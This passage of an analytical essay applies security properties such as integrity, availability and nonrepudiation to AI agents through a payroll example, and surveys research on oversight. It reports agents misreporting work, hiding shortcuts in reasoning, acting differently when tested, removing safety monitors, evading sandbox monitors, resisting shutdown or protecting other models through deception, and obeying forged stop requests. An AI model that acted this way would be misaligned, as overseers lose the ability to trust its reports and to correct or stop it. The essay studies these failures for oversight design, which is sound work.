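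**Omissions** are harder to classify, because every report leaves something out. The accounts program in Parker's integrity example lacked a check that the software company's master copy included, so anyone who compared the two could see that it was missing. An agent's summary has no master copy, so whether it is complete depends on what the manager asked for. If she asked for the status of every payment, a list of the 391 that went through is incomplete. The same list is complete if she asked only which payments went through, though she may still think that everyone got paid.

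OpenAI's agent gave a report of that second kind. The researcher's condition concerned messages, and the agent truthfully reported that it had sent none. That fully answered the condition, but the researcher still didn't learn that the alerts had stopped.

The payroll company can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what a report must contain. Parker suggests sequence numbers and totals. If October's payments carry the numbers 1 to 400 and the report has to account for each one, a simple program will find the nine gaps. It won't find an event that nobody thought to require in the report, such as a silenced alert.

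### A penalty that produced silence

Google has measured omissions in a model's written reasoning, the text the model produces before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to that reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

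The 61% refers to vocabulary, not the number of shortcuts. If the suspicious features are a fair guide to that number, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have left about 46 of the 126 unmentioned, up from 11 of the 100, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. An overseer who judged the run by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though the behavior got worse.

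In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run. The run was small, though, and Google didn't use it for any production model. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

It is debatable whether the silent shortcuts violate completeness, because nobody had promised that the reasoning would be a full account of the work, even if overseers like to read it as one. A company that wants to rely on the reasoning has to treat it as a report with required contents, but enforcing that requirement with penalties may lead to the same result Google got.

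### Agents that recognize a test

An agent can mislead its overseers without leaving anything false or missing in any record. Suppose the company runs the payroll agent through 1,000 simulated Decembers, and each time the agent asks before changing the pay date. The test report records this correctly. In the real December, the agent pays early without asking. The company wrongly inferred from the test that the agent would also ask first in real use, but accuracy and completeness apply to the test report, not to that inference.

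Of Parker's six properties, utility comes closest, because the company has a correct and complete test result that doesn't serve its purpose. But in Parker's example, the owner could tell that the file was unreadable, whereas the payroll company doesn't know that its result is useless. The oversight property from *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* doesn't fit well either, because it requires important actions to remain observable, and the company could observe every action in both Decembers.

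A better candidate is **evaluation invariance**, which is a property of the agent rather than its records. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines it as the extent to which a model behaves consistently whether or not it believes it is in a test. Assessing it requires comparing runs, so no single record can show whether an agent has it.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained models to reason about a set of principles against such actions before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote that they were probably in a test, and further experiments showed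 that awareness of being tested itself made covert actions rarer, so the researchers couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Later figures come partly from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests:

| Model | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 29% of transcripts | The model privately considered that it might be in a test. |
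| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audit | 43% of transcripts | Awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, UK government test | 96% of runs | The model considered whether it was in an evaluation. |

The first figure appears in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The last comes from the December 2026 results of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) summarizes those results. The three figures don't form a trend, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it, and believe it without acting differently.

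The 43% can be compared more fairly with results from earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic had an investigator review each transcript using tools for reading a model's internal states, and a judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to something the model did. Three earlier Claude models had reached that level in 32% to 36% of transcripts. But cheema complains that the system card gives little indication of how much the awareness changed behavior, or whether the change was for better or worse. Without that information, a reader can't correct the other test results for the effect of awareness.

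*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent on a long task runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests. Most people assume that an agent behaves better in a test, as Claude did in Anthropic's blackmail simulations.

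Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct objective moved its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective moved the rate in the opposite direction. The gaps were largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the objective. So awareness of a test is not itself deception, and the 96% doesn't show that Claude Mythos 5.2 misled anyone.

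An agent that looks worse in tests than at work also gives its overseers a false picture. The payroll company might reject a good agent because of its test results, though few people would say the agent had deceived the company. The term "evaluation invariance" names the property missing in both cases without implying a motive.

Agents also change their behavior in smaller ways when they are watched. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was reading it, though everything they did write may have been true.

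### What a perfect log can't show

The payroll company might try to solve the problem with a log that nobody can alter, containing every tool call, every report and all of the agent's written reasoning. The log would have perfect integrity, but it would accurately record the agent's false claim that it had matched all 400 payments.

The recorded actions may not reveal that the claim is false. They might show that the agent opened all eight pages of the bank statement, but it could have done so without comparing them with the ledger. AISI tested how much a monitor misses when it is given only an agent's actions. Models tried to leave a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

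That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. But it failed to recognize many attempts even though it had access to the actions involved.

The agent's reasoning could fill that gap if the agent wrote all of it down, but newer models can reason more without writing it down. In another AISI test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without showing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A log of everything such a model wrote could omit much of how it reached a decision.

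Reasoning in the log may also be unsound. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI test of its hacking skills, attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

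Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other developers' models. The model's answers to direct questions count against the explanation that the attack was an honest misunderstanding, but an investigator who took the logged reasoning at face value would have accepted that explanation.

AISI uses the term **monitorability** for the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as a property of the system itself, so the payroll company can't secure it just by protecting the log. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

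Logs are still worth protecting. OpenAI reported that its agents had sometimes tried to alter the records of their own runs, which the triad covers as a threat to integrity. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in tampering with its reasoning. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) writes that agents in recent incidents left a great deal of evidence because current systems are still bad at hiding misbehavior, but recommends treating their transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input.

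### Signatures and responsible people

**Nonrepudiation**, or proof of who did what, usually relies on a digital signature. The program that runs the payroll agent signs each report with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the report came from the agent's account and that nobody has changed it since.

Parker lists "repudiate", which he explains as "reject as untrue", among the threats to integrity and authenticity. OpenAI's agent did this when it denied removing the monitor. A signed record of the agent's actions would let a user refute such a denial.

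A signature proves who wrote a report but not whether it is true, so it is most useful in a dispute. If the agent signed a claim of 400 matches but its signed log contains only 200 comparisons, the firm that supplied the agent can't argue that a clerk edited the report. This works only if each agent has its own key. In both of OpenAI's incidents, an agent had handed part of the work to a second agent, and a shared key would not show which agent had done what.

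Signatures can help with selective behavior by showing that the model now running the payroll is the same version that passed the test, but they can't show that it behaves as it did in the test.

**Accountability** adds a person who has to answer for the report. Parker recommended holding people accountable for their duties as one remedy for negligence. An agent has no career to lose, so the company has to name somebody, such as the payroll manager. She then has a reason to compare a few payments with the bank statement before she passes the summary on. If she signs without checking, her signature makes things worse, because the finance department will trust the report more even though it is no more likely to be true.

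### The pattern-matching objection

A skeptic can object that "deception" is the wrong word for what a language model does. End-of-job reports in training text usually say that the job is done. A model that continues this pattern will write the same thing whether or not the job is done, so a false report is closer to boilerplate than to a lie.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) found that the research had not ruled this out. They reviewed 19 studies, and three of the researchers independently rated how well each study measured what it was meant to measure, how much of the subject it covered and how far its results would apply outside the experiment. They made seven such assessments for strategic deception, more than for any other behavior, and judged the evidence "weakly plausible". In their scheme,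 this means that some evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that deception is improbable. One limitation was that artificial prompts could have led models to match a pattern instead of pursuing a goal.

They were more doubtful about situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. They rated it "weakly implausible", partly because a model may have memorized facts about itself. AISI's 96% doesn't refute that rating, since a model can write about being in a test out of habit. But their review covers models only up to mid-2025, and the models in AISI's tests are more than a year newer.

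Hsu and Arnesen's results partly support the skeptic. Models that guess what a test is about, and do worse when they guess wrong, seem more likely to be misunderstanding the test than hiding something. The findings of Järviniemi and colleagues are harder to explain as ignorance, because the model could state the relevant fact but acted against it. That doesn't establish a plan to deceive either, since a model may fail to apply in one setting what it can state in another.

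OpenAI says that it lacks a "satisfying explanation" for its own agents' behavior. It intends to build paired evaluations to find out whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or had a particular tendency to evade it. A pair could put an agent in two situations that differ only in whether the program in its way is a safety monitor or some other background program. Carelessness would be enough to explain the removals if the agent removed both programs equally often, but it would be a less adequate explanation if the agent removed the monitor more often.

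For the payroll company, the answer affects the remedy more than the classification. The report about 400 payments is inaccurate either way, and nine drivers are waiting for their wages. If the agent is filling in a form letter, a better form may be enough, such as one that requires the bank's reference number for every payment. If it adapts to what the manager checks, it may also make misleading entries in the new form wherever it expects her not to look.

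## Erosion of principal control: is an available off switch enough?

If the payroll manager finds that her agent's reports are unreliable, she can suspend the agent. That helps only if it stops when told to and the company can manage without it. After the agent has spent two years writing scripts that nobody else understands, it may still stop within a minute, but the company may then be unable to pay four hundred people on Friday.

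### The stop command as a service

A defender of the triad can treat the stop command as a service, like email or the payroll database. ISO's definition of availability requires a service to be "usable on demand by an authorized entity". If the manager suspends the agent and it continues to send payments, the command did not meet that requirement. If the agent finishes its batch and stops an hour later, the command was unavailable for an hour.

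Integrity covers the case where an agent marks its own payment as approved, because the agent has put a false entry in the approval record. If the agent removes someone's name from the list of people who may suspend it, it has corrupted the list and also made the stop command unavailable to that person.

Keeping an off switch available is the triad's best answer to the erosion of control. It covers the case people worry about most, an agent that resists shutdown, whatever the agent's reason for resisting.

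### Whether models stop when told

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models respond to a request to stop. They cut off a recording of an agent partway through a job, inserted the request and observed what the model did next. The six versions of the request ranged from "Stop now, please" to a notice that the job had been cancelled.

The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask a separate program to check the request's digital signature. The experiment had 63,000 trials, using 50 software tasks from each of three collections, ten stopping points and six requests.

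The researchers also ran a smaller version without the signature check, and another in which they hid a forged stop request in a file or query result that the agent read. The right response to the forged request was to keep working. The table gives the results for one of the three collections, Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a forged request, without check |
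|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

When they had no way to check stop requests, most models that reliably obeyed real ones also obeyed many forged ones. Under the triad, ignoring a real request and obeying a forged one both count as losses of availability, because the manager loses the use of the stop command in the first case and the company loses the agent's work in the second. A signature lets the agent tell real requests from forged ones, and six of the seven models had fewer failures to stop when they could check one.

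Some models carried on after the check confirmed the request to stop. In recordings of real developers' sessions, only 1.4% of responses failed to stop, but 61% of those failures came after a successful check. In another case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because the model had not yet submitted a finished repair.

Agents that fail to stop may also give no sign of refusing. In 77% of the failures in runs without a signature check, the agent neither stopped nor formally refused or postponed. A payroll company that watched only for refusals would miss these failures.

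These trials measured a response to a single message, and the researchers blocked any commands the models tried to run. The trials also did not test whether an agent would try to prevent a shutdown request. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score.

Older models resisted more actively in tests where the model to be shut down was another one. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were given a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven acted to preserve the other model, and the researchers list deception and disabling the shutdown mechanism among the methods used. A payroll company that relies on one agent to suspend another should therefore test that arrangement too.

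According to another article in Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing once the prompt no longer stressed the importance of the goal. The team said businesses almost never use such language. But Dawn Song, one of the researchers behind the working paper, said her team's prompts had not used it either.

### A working button that nobody presses

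In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses the case to show that stopping something takes more than a working button.

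Perez, a law professor, asks four questions about any means of stopping a system:

- What can someone stop, and how quickly and safely?
- Who has the authority to stop it?
- What evidence justifies stopping it?
- Whose knowledge counts in that decision?

Availability addresses the first question, and the words "authorized entity" in ISO's definition touch on the second. The payroll manager also needs answers to the other two: how many wrong wages would justify suspending the agent on payday, and whether she can act on a driver's complaint or must wait for an auditor.

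The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may restart.

Perez also examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly the legal authority to intervene in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, and mostly the technical means in cases involving agents and systems that cause physical harm.

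That second result favors the triad, because it suggests that people who deal with agents often lack a usable off switch. The figures are rough, however, partly because two language models classified the incidents. The incidents also came from the AI Incident Database, and someone who stops an agent before it does any damage has little reason to report it there.

### Approving without reading

The payroll manager also controls her agent by approving its actions. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these permission requests and warns of **approval fatigue**, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

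Most of the requests may deserve approval, so the 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show fatigue. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many harmful ones people approve.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

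Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong, and so haven't necessarily given up oversight. That interpretation is reasonable, but not every interruption is a correction. When Anthropic sorted interruptions by reason, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, the largest group. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they had already received enough help.

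Human oversight was also less common on complex tasks. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

These data come from one company's products, mostly from software work, and a Claude model classified them. Anthropic couldn't see whether its customers reviewed the work later. The study measures how often people intervene, but not how often they should have intervened and didn't.

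**A second model as approver.** In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model makes most of the approval decisions. In tests, this model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic considers auto mode an improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but arguably a step backward for anyone who checks every action carefully.

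Suppose the payroll manager approves sixty changes in ten minutes without reading them. The record of her approvals is accurate, complete and available, so the company has lost nothing by ISO's definition. A defender of the triad could say that an approval implies someone checked the change, so each unread approval is a false statement and therefore a loss of integrity. But by that argument the manager corrupted the record, and the agent only asked too often. She needs fewer requests and enough information to judge the important ones, which better protection of the record wouldn't give her.

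### A switch the company can't afford to use

The manager's other difficulty is that the company depends on the agent. Like the administrator whose children are hostages, she has full access to a control but isn't free to use it as she should.

The triad can account for part of this problem. If suspending one component would stop everyone's pay, the payroll service has an availability problem even while everything works. Companies deal with such problems by keeping a fallback, so this one could pay a firm to run its payroll by hand once a quarter. A security department that took availability seriously would have asked for that fallback before the clerks moved to other jobs.

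However, a fallback doesn't restore the manager's ability to correct the agent. She may want it to calculate overtime differently, which means changing scripts she can't follow. The scripts are accurate, and she can open them at any time. Parker's utility comes closer to describing the problem, because the information is in a form she can't use. But another programmer might understand the scripts, so the problem lies as much in what the company's staff know as in the files.

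Parker's **possession** looks more promising, but his examples involve control of information, such as stolen tapes or pirated software. Its promise comes from the word "control", since security writers often call it "possession or control" and the dictionary definition Parker adopted includes taking something "into one's control or holding at one's disposal". The payroll company has full possession of the agent's scripts and instructions, including every copy, but still can't direct the agent effectively.

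The concept of possession does help explain why an off switch can fail when an agent copies itself. If the payroll agent has started a second copy on an outside server, suspending the first may leave the second running, because the company no longer has exclusive possession of the agent's files. Possession therefore covers part of the problem of stopping an agent, but it doesn't address how to steer one.

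### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers fear that whole societies could end up in the payroll company's position. Uuk and colleagues describe **passive loss of control**, a category from the International AI Safety Report. In this scenario, people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or face competition, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee.

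Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave this concern its best-known form in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in these roles, organizations that refuse to use it fall behind.
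3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, even if every law and off switch remains in place.
4. These losses reinforce one another. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can influence the rules that might have slowed its spread. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the process.

None of these steps requires an AI system to deceive anyone or resist shutdown. Every system could keep its information confidential, accurate and available throughout.

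A serious objection is that delegation isn't the same as loss of control. A company's owner doesn't lose control of it by hiring a capable manager. People would still have their property and votes, and they could use AI advisers to find out where delegation was harming their interests. If it was, they could start making decisions themselves again, much as experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do.

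But a user can easily interrupt an agent, while a company that returns to human clerks has to pay more than its rivals do. Each company might prefer that all of them use clerks but be unwilling to switch back first. The objection therefore depends on people being able to act together, for instance through law, while they still have enough influence to do so. It also depends on AI advisers faithfully serving the people they advise, which is less certain if agents drift or mislead their overseers.

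The argument is hard to test because its crucial third step is about how institutions would behave under conditions that don't yet exist. Figures on how often programmers approve an agent's actions can show that people delegate more as they gain experience, but not that they eventually become unable to stop.

### Corrigibility

Another approach is to ask for an agent that helps people keep control. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on how such systems fail, defines **corrigibility** as an agent's "amenability to correction, modification, or shutdown by authorised humans". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent in 2015:

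- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system evolves.

Biyani and colleagues tested only part of the first condition. The payroll agent could pass their test and still fail the fourth, because each month its scripts made it harder to correct. A corrigible agent would have written scripts the manager could follow and told her when a change would make the old procedure unusable. The fourth condition describes the erosion of control better than any of the triad's three properties, but it doesn't account for all of it, because the company itself moved its clerks to other jobs.

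*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes corrigible agents, which defer to people with legitimate authority, from submissive agents, which follow anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. By that standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro was submissive when it stopped in response to 26 of 32 forged requests.

*The Pushback Paradox* (2026) also describes a conflict between wanting a model to object to instructions that would lead to bad outcomes and the risk that a model that resists instructions may also resist correction. This conflict eases if the agent can object without resisting. The payroll agent could tell the manager that suspending it today will delay four hundred payments, and then stop anyway. The conflict returns if she orders it to do something harmful, such as falsify a tax return. An agent that refuses is harder to direct, but it can still accept being switched off.

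Some researchers want to make agents indifferent to how long they run, so that they have no reason to avoid shutdown. In an experiment Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues had agents collect coins in a simple game, where they could press a button to make the game last longer, and trained them to choose at random between short and long games. Thorstad objects that such an agent would choose the short game half the time even if the long one offered far more coins, so its indifference would make it less useful.

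### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposes another reason for an agent to leave its off switch alone. An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can benefit from letting the principal decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the payroll agent finds two records under the name J. Martin and considers merging them. If they belong to the same person, merging them is worth +10 to the company. If they belong to two people, merging them is worth −20, because one of them won't get paid. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that they belong to the same person. It has three options:

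- **Merge the records.** The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- **Leave them alone.** The value is 0.
- **Let the manager decide.** She knows the staff, so she will approve a correct merger and stop a wrong one. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

The agent does best by letting her decide, so it has a reason to keep her veto working. This can be true even when the merger looks like a good idea. If the agent were 90% sure, merging would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, but asking would be worth 9. In general, if U is the value of an action to the principal, then

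average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0).

The left side is the value of letting a well-informed principal decide, because she replaces every negative outcome with zero. The right side is the best the agent can do alone. So asking is never worse than acting alone, as long as asking doesn't itself reduce the value of the outcome and the other assumptions hold.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) identifies two of those assumptions. The agent must have well-calibrated uncertainty, and it must regard the human's decisions as rational enough to indicate what the human wants. The example shows what happens when these and other assumptions fail.

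An overconfident agent expects little benefit from asking. If it estimates a 99% chance that the records match, it values merging at 9.7 and asking at 9.9. If the delay lowers the value of asking by 0.5, to 9.4, the agent will merge the records without asking. If the true chance is 60%, merging has an expected value of −2.

Asking is less valuable when the manager is tired. Suppose she approves every correct merger but also approves a share b of the wrong ones. Asking is then worth 6 − 8b. If she approves three quarters of the wrong mergers, the value is zero, the same as if the agent had left the records alone. If she approves all of them, the value is −2, the same as if the agent had merged the records without asking. Approval fatigue can therefore eliminate the benefit of asking even when the approval step works perfectly.

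**An agent with a different aim** may not value her decision at all. If the payroll agent's aim has drifted toward keeping as few records as possible, the merger serves that aim whether or not the records match, and her veto can only hinder it.

**A misleading agent** can control her decision. If it falsely tells her that the two addresses match, she will approve the merger she would otherwise have stopped. An overseer often gets the facts from the agent, whereas the game assumes that she knows them.

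Thorstad extends the idea from approvals to stop requests. A sudden order to stop from the manager is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about the outcome should become less confident in its plan. Thorstad uses this argument to criticize a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome if it keeps running will reliably try to prevent its shutdown.

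Thorstad replies that Thornley's model leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until someone objects.

Thorstad's reply is more reassuring about extreme cases than about ordinary ones. It is about shutdown when the agent's actions would cause a catastrophe for humanity, and an agent would have to care very little about people to continue after a clear warning of that. An agent could care much more about people and still finish a batch of payments after its manager had told it to stop. Some of the models in Biyani and colleagues' trials did the same with unfinished software work.

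### The October 2026 review

Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence for eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They judged the evidence for loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", the same rating they gave the evidence for strategic deception.

The researchers also worked out how their judgments would change if they scored the studies more strictly or more leniently.

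| Property | Strict scoring | Published judgment | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: pursuing goals independently | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization: learning a goal that fits training but not later use | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
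| Persuasion: changing people's minds | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how its work is scored | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing about itself and its circumstances | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |
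| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs for a purpose | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The judgment on self-preservation rests on only two studies, one of them Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment. Both put models in artificial crises and drew attention to the models' goals, so the models may have been role-playing or following instructions. Neither tested for slower forms of self-preservation, such as acquiring resources or acting well in advance to prevent a shutdown.

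The review predates the newer shutdown tests, and later evidence may also change its judgment on situational awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. However, the model may have memorized what tests look like.

The review's subject is narrower than the payroll company's problem. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's point of view, as a failure to reliably predict or steer a system. A developer could steer its model well and still leave a customer with less control, for example by training the model to refuse some of the customer's instructions. They also exclude passive loss of control, so their verdict doesn't cover a manager who has a working off switch but no other way to pay her staff.

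## Which of these properties can be checked while an agent runs?

Some of the proposed properties, such as corrigibility and evaluation invariance, concern what an agent would do in other circumstances. The payroll company may want both, but a program monitoring the agent may never observe either one failing. People therefore also disagree about whether a property that no mechanism can check should count as a security property. Computer scientists worked out much of what a mechanism can check long before AI agents existed.

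### Bad things and good things

A trace is a step-by-step record of one run of a system. A **trace property** is a requirement that someone can judge true or false of a single trace, without looking at any other. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, described two kinds:

- A **safety property** means that nothing bad happens. If something bad does happen, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can undo it.
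- A **liveness property** means that something good eventually happens. Whatever has happened so far, the good thing is still possible.

A "safety" property in this sense doesn't have to prevent accidents. For example, "the agent never writes an email in capital letters" is a safety property, although breaking it would hurt nobody.

"The agent never pays the same wage twice" is a safety property too, because a second payment permanently violates it. "Every driver eventually receives their wages" is a liveness property. A driver who has waited six months can't use the log to prove a violation, because the payment might still arrive tomorrow. Adding a deadline, such as the end of October, turns the requirement into a safety property, because a later payment can't undo the violation.

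In formal terms, a property P is a set of traces, the ones that satisfy it:

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in P.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "the agent pays every driver exactly once" combines the safety property "it never pays a driver twice" with the liveness property "it eventually pays every driver". An agent that does nothing satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property.

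### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a single run and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and the access controls in an operating system work this way. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

1. The monitor sees only one run, so the rule must be one that a run can satisfy or break by itself.
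2. The monitor can't see the future, so it can't let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will put it right.
3. The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, so there must be a point at which the run has definitely gone wrong.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents with the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the monitor allows a payment and no confirmation comes, it can't get the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have followed the rule. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment in a queue until the confirmation arrives, but that fails if the confirmation has to come from the bank that receives the money.

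Being a safety property isn't enough to make a rule enforceable, because Schneider's monitor also depends on several assumptions:

- **It can stop the system.** "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the database" is a safety property, but a monitor can't stop the clock.
- **The system can't interfere with it.** One of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor during ordinary engineering work, so a company can't take this for granted.
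- **It sees every relevant step.** PocketOS's agent deleted the database with a token from an unrelated file. A monitor that watched only the tools meant for the task could have missed the deletion.
- **It has enough memory for the rule.** Schneider thought this would rarely matter in practice.

Schneider also applied the result to familiar security requirements. Access control is a safety property, because an unauthorized operation is a bad thing that happens at a definite step. Availability is not a safety property if it means that nobody is denied a resource forever, since access might always come later. It becomes one with a time limit, but then the monitor has the problem with the clock. Restrictions on what people can infer from a system's behavior aren't safety properties either, because they aren't trace properties at all.

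### Requirements that compare runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named requirements that depend on several runs. A trace property is a set of allowed traces, while a **hyperproperty** is a set of allowed systems, each represented by all the traces it can produce. For example, a requirement that response time average under one second across all runs is a hyperproperty. One slow run doesn't break it by itself, because the average also depends on the other runs.

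Another example is **noninterference**, an established confidentiality requirement. It means that the actions of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance see. To find out whether a secret affected the output, you have to know what the output would have been without it.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI scheduling assistant with the same problem. A user lets it share which times are free, but not why the others are taken. In one run, the user is busy with an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slots are free but the busy time is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is fine on its own, but comparing them shows that the secret reason influenced the choice, so someone who knew the pattern could learn about the interview.

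Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor limited to one run can't catch any such leak unless it also raises false alarms. The requirement is that two runs with the same permitted information produce the same disclosure. No single run can break this requirement, because any run agrees with itself, so a monitor that flags one raises a false alarm, however intelligent the monitor is.

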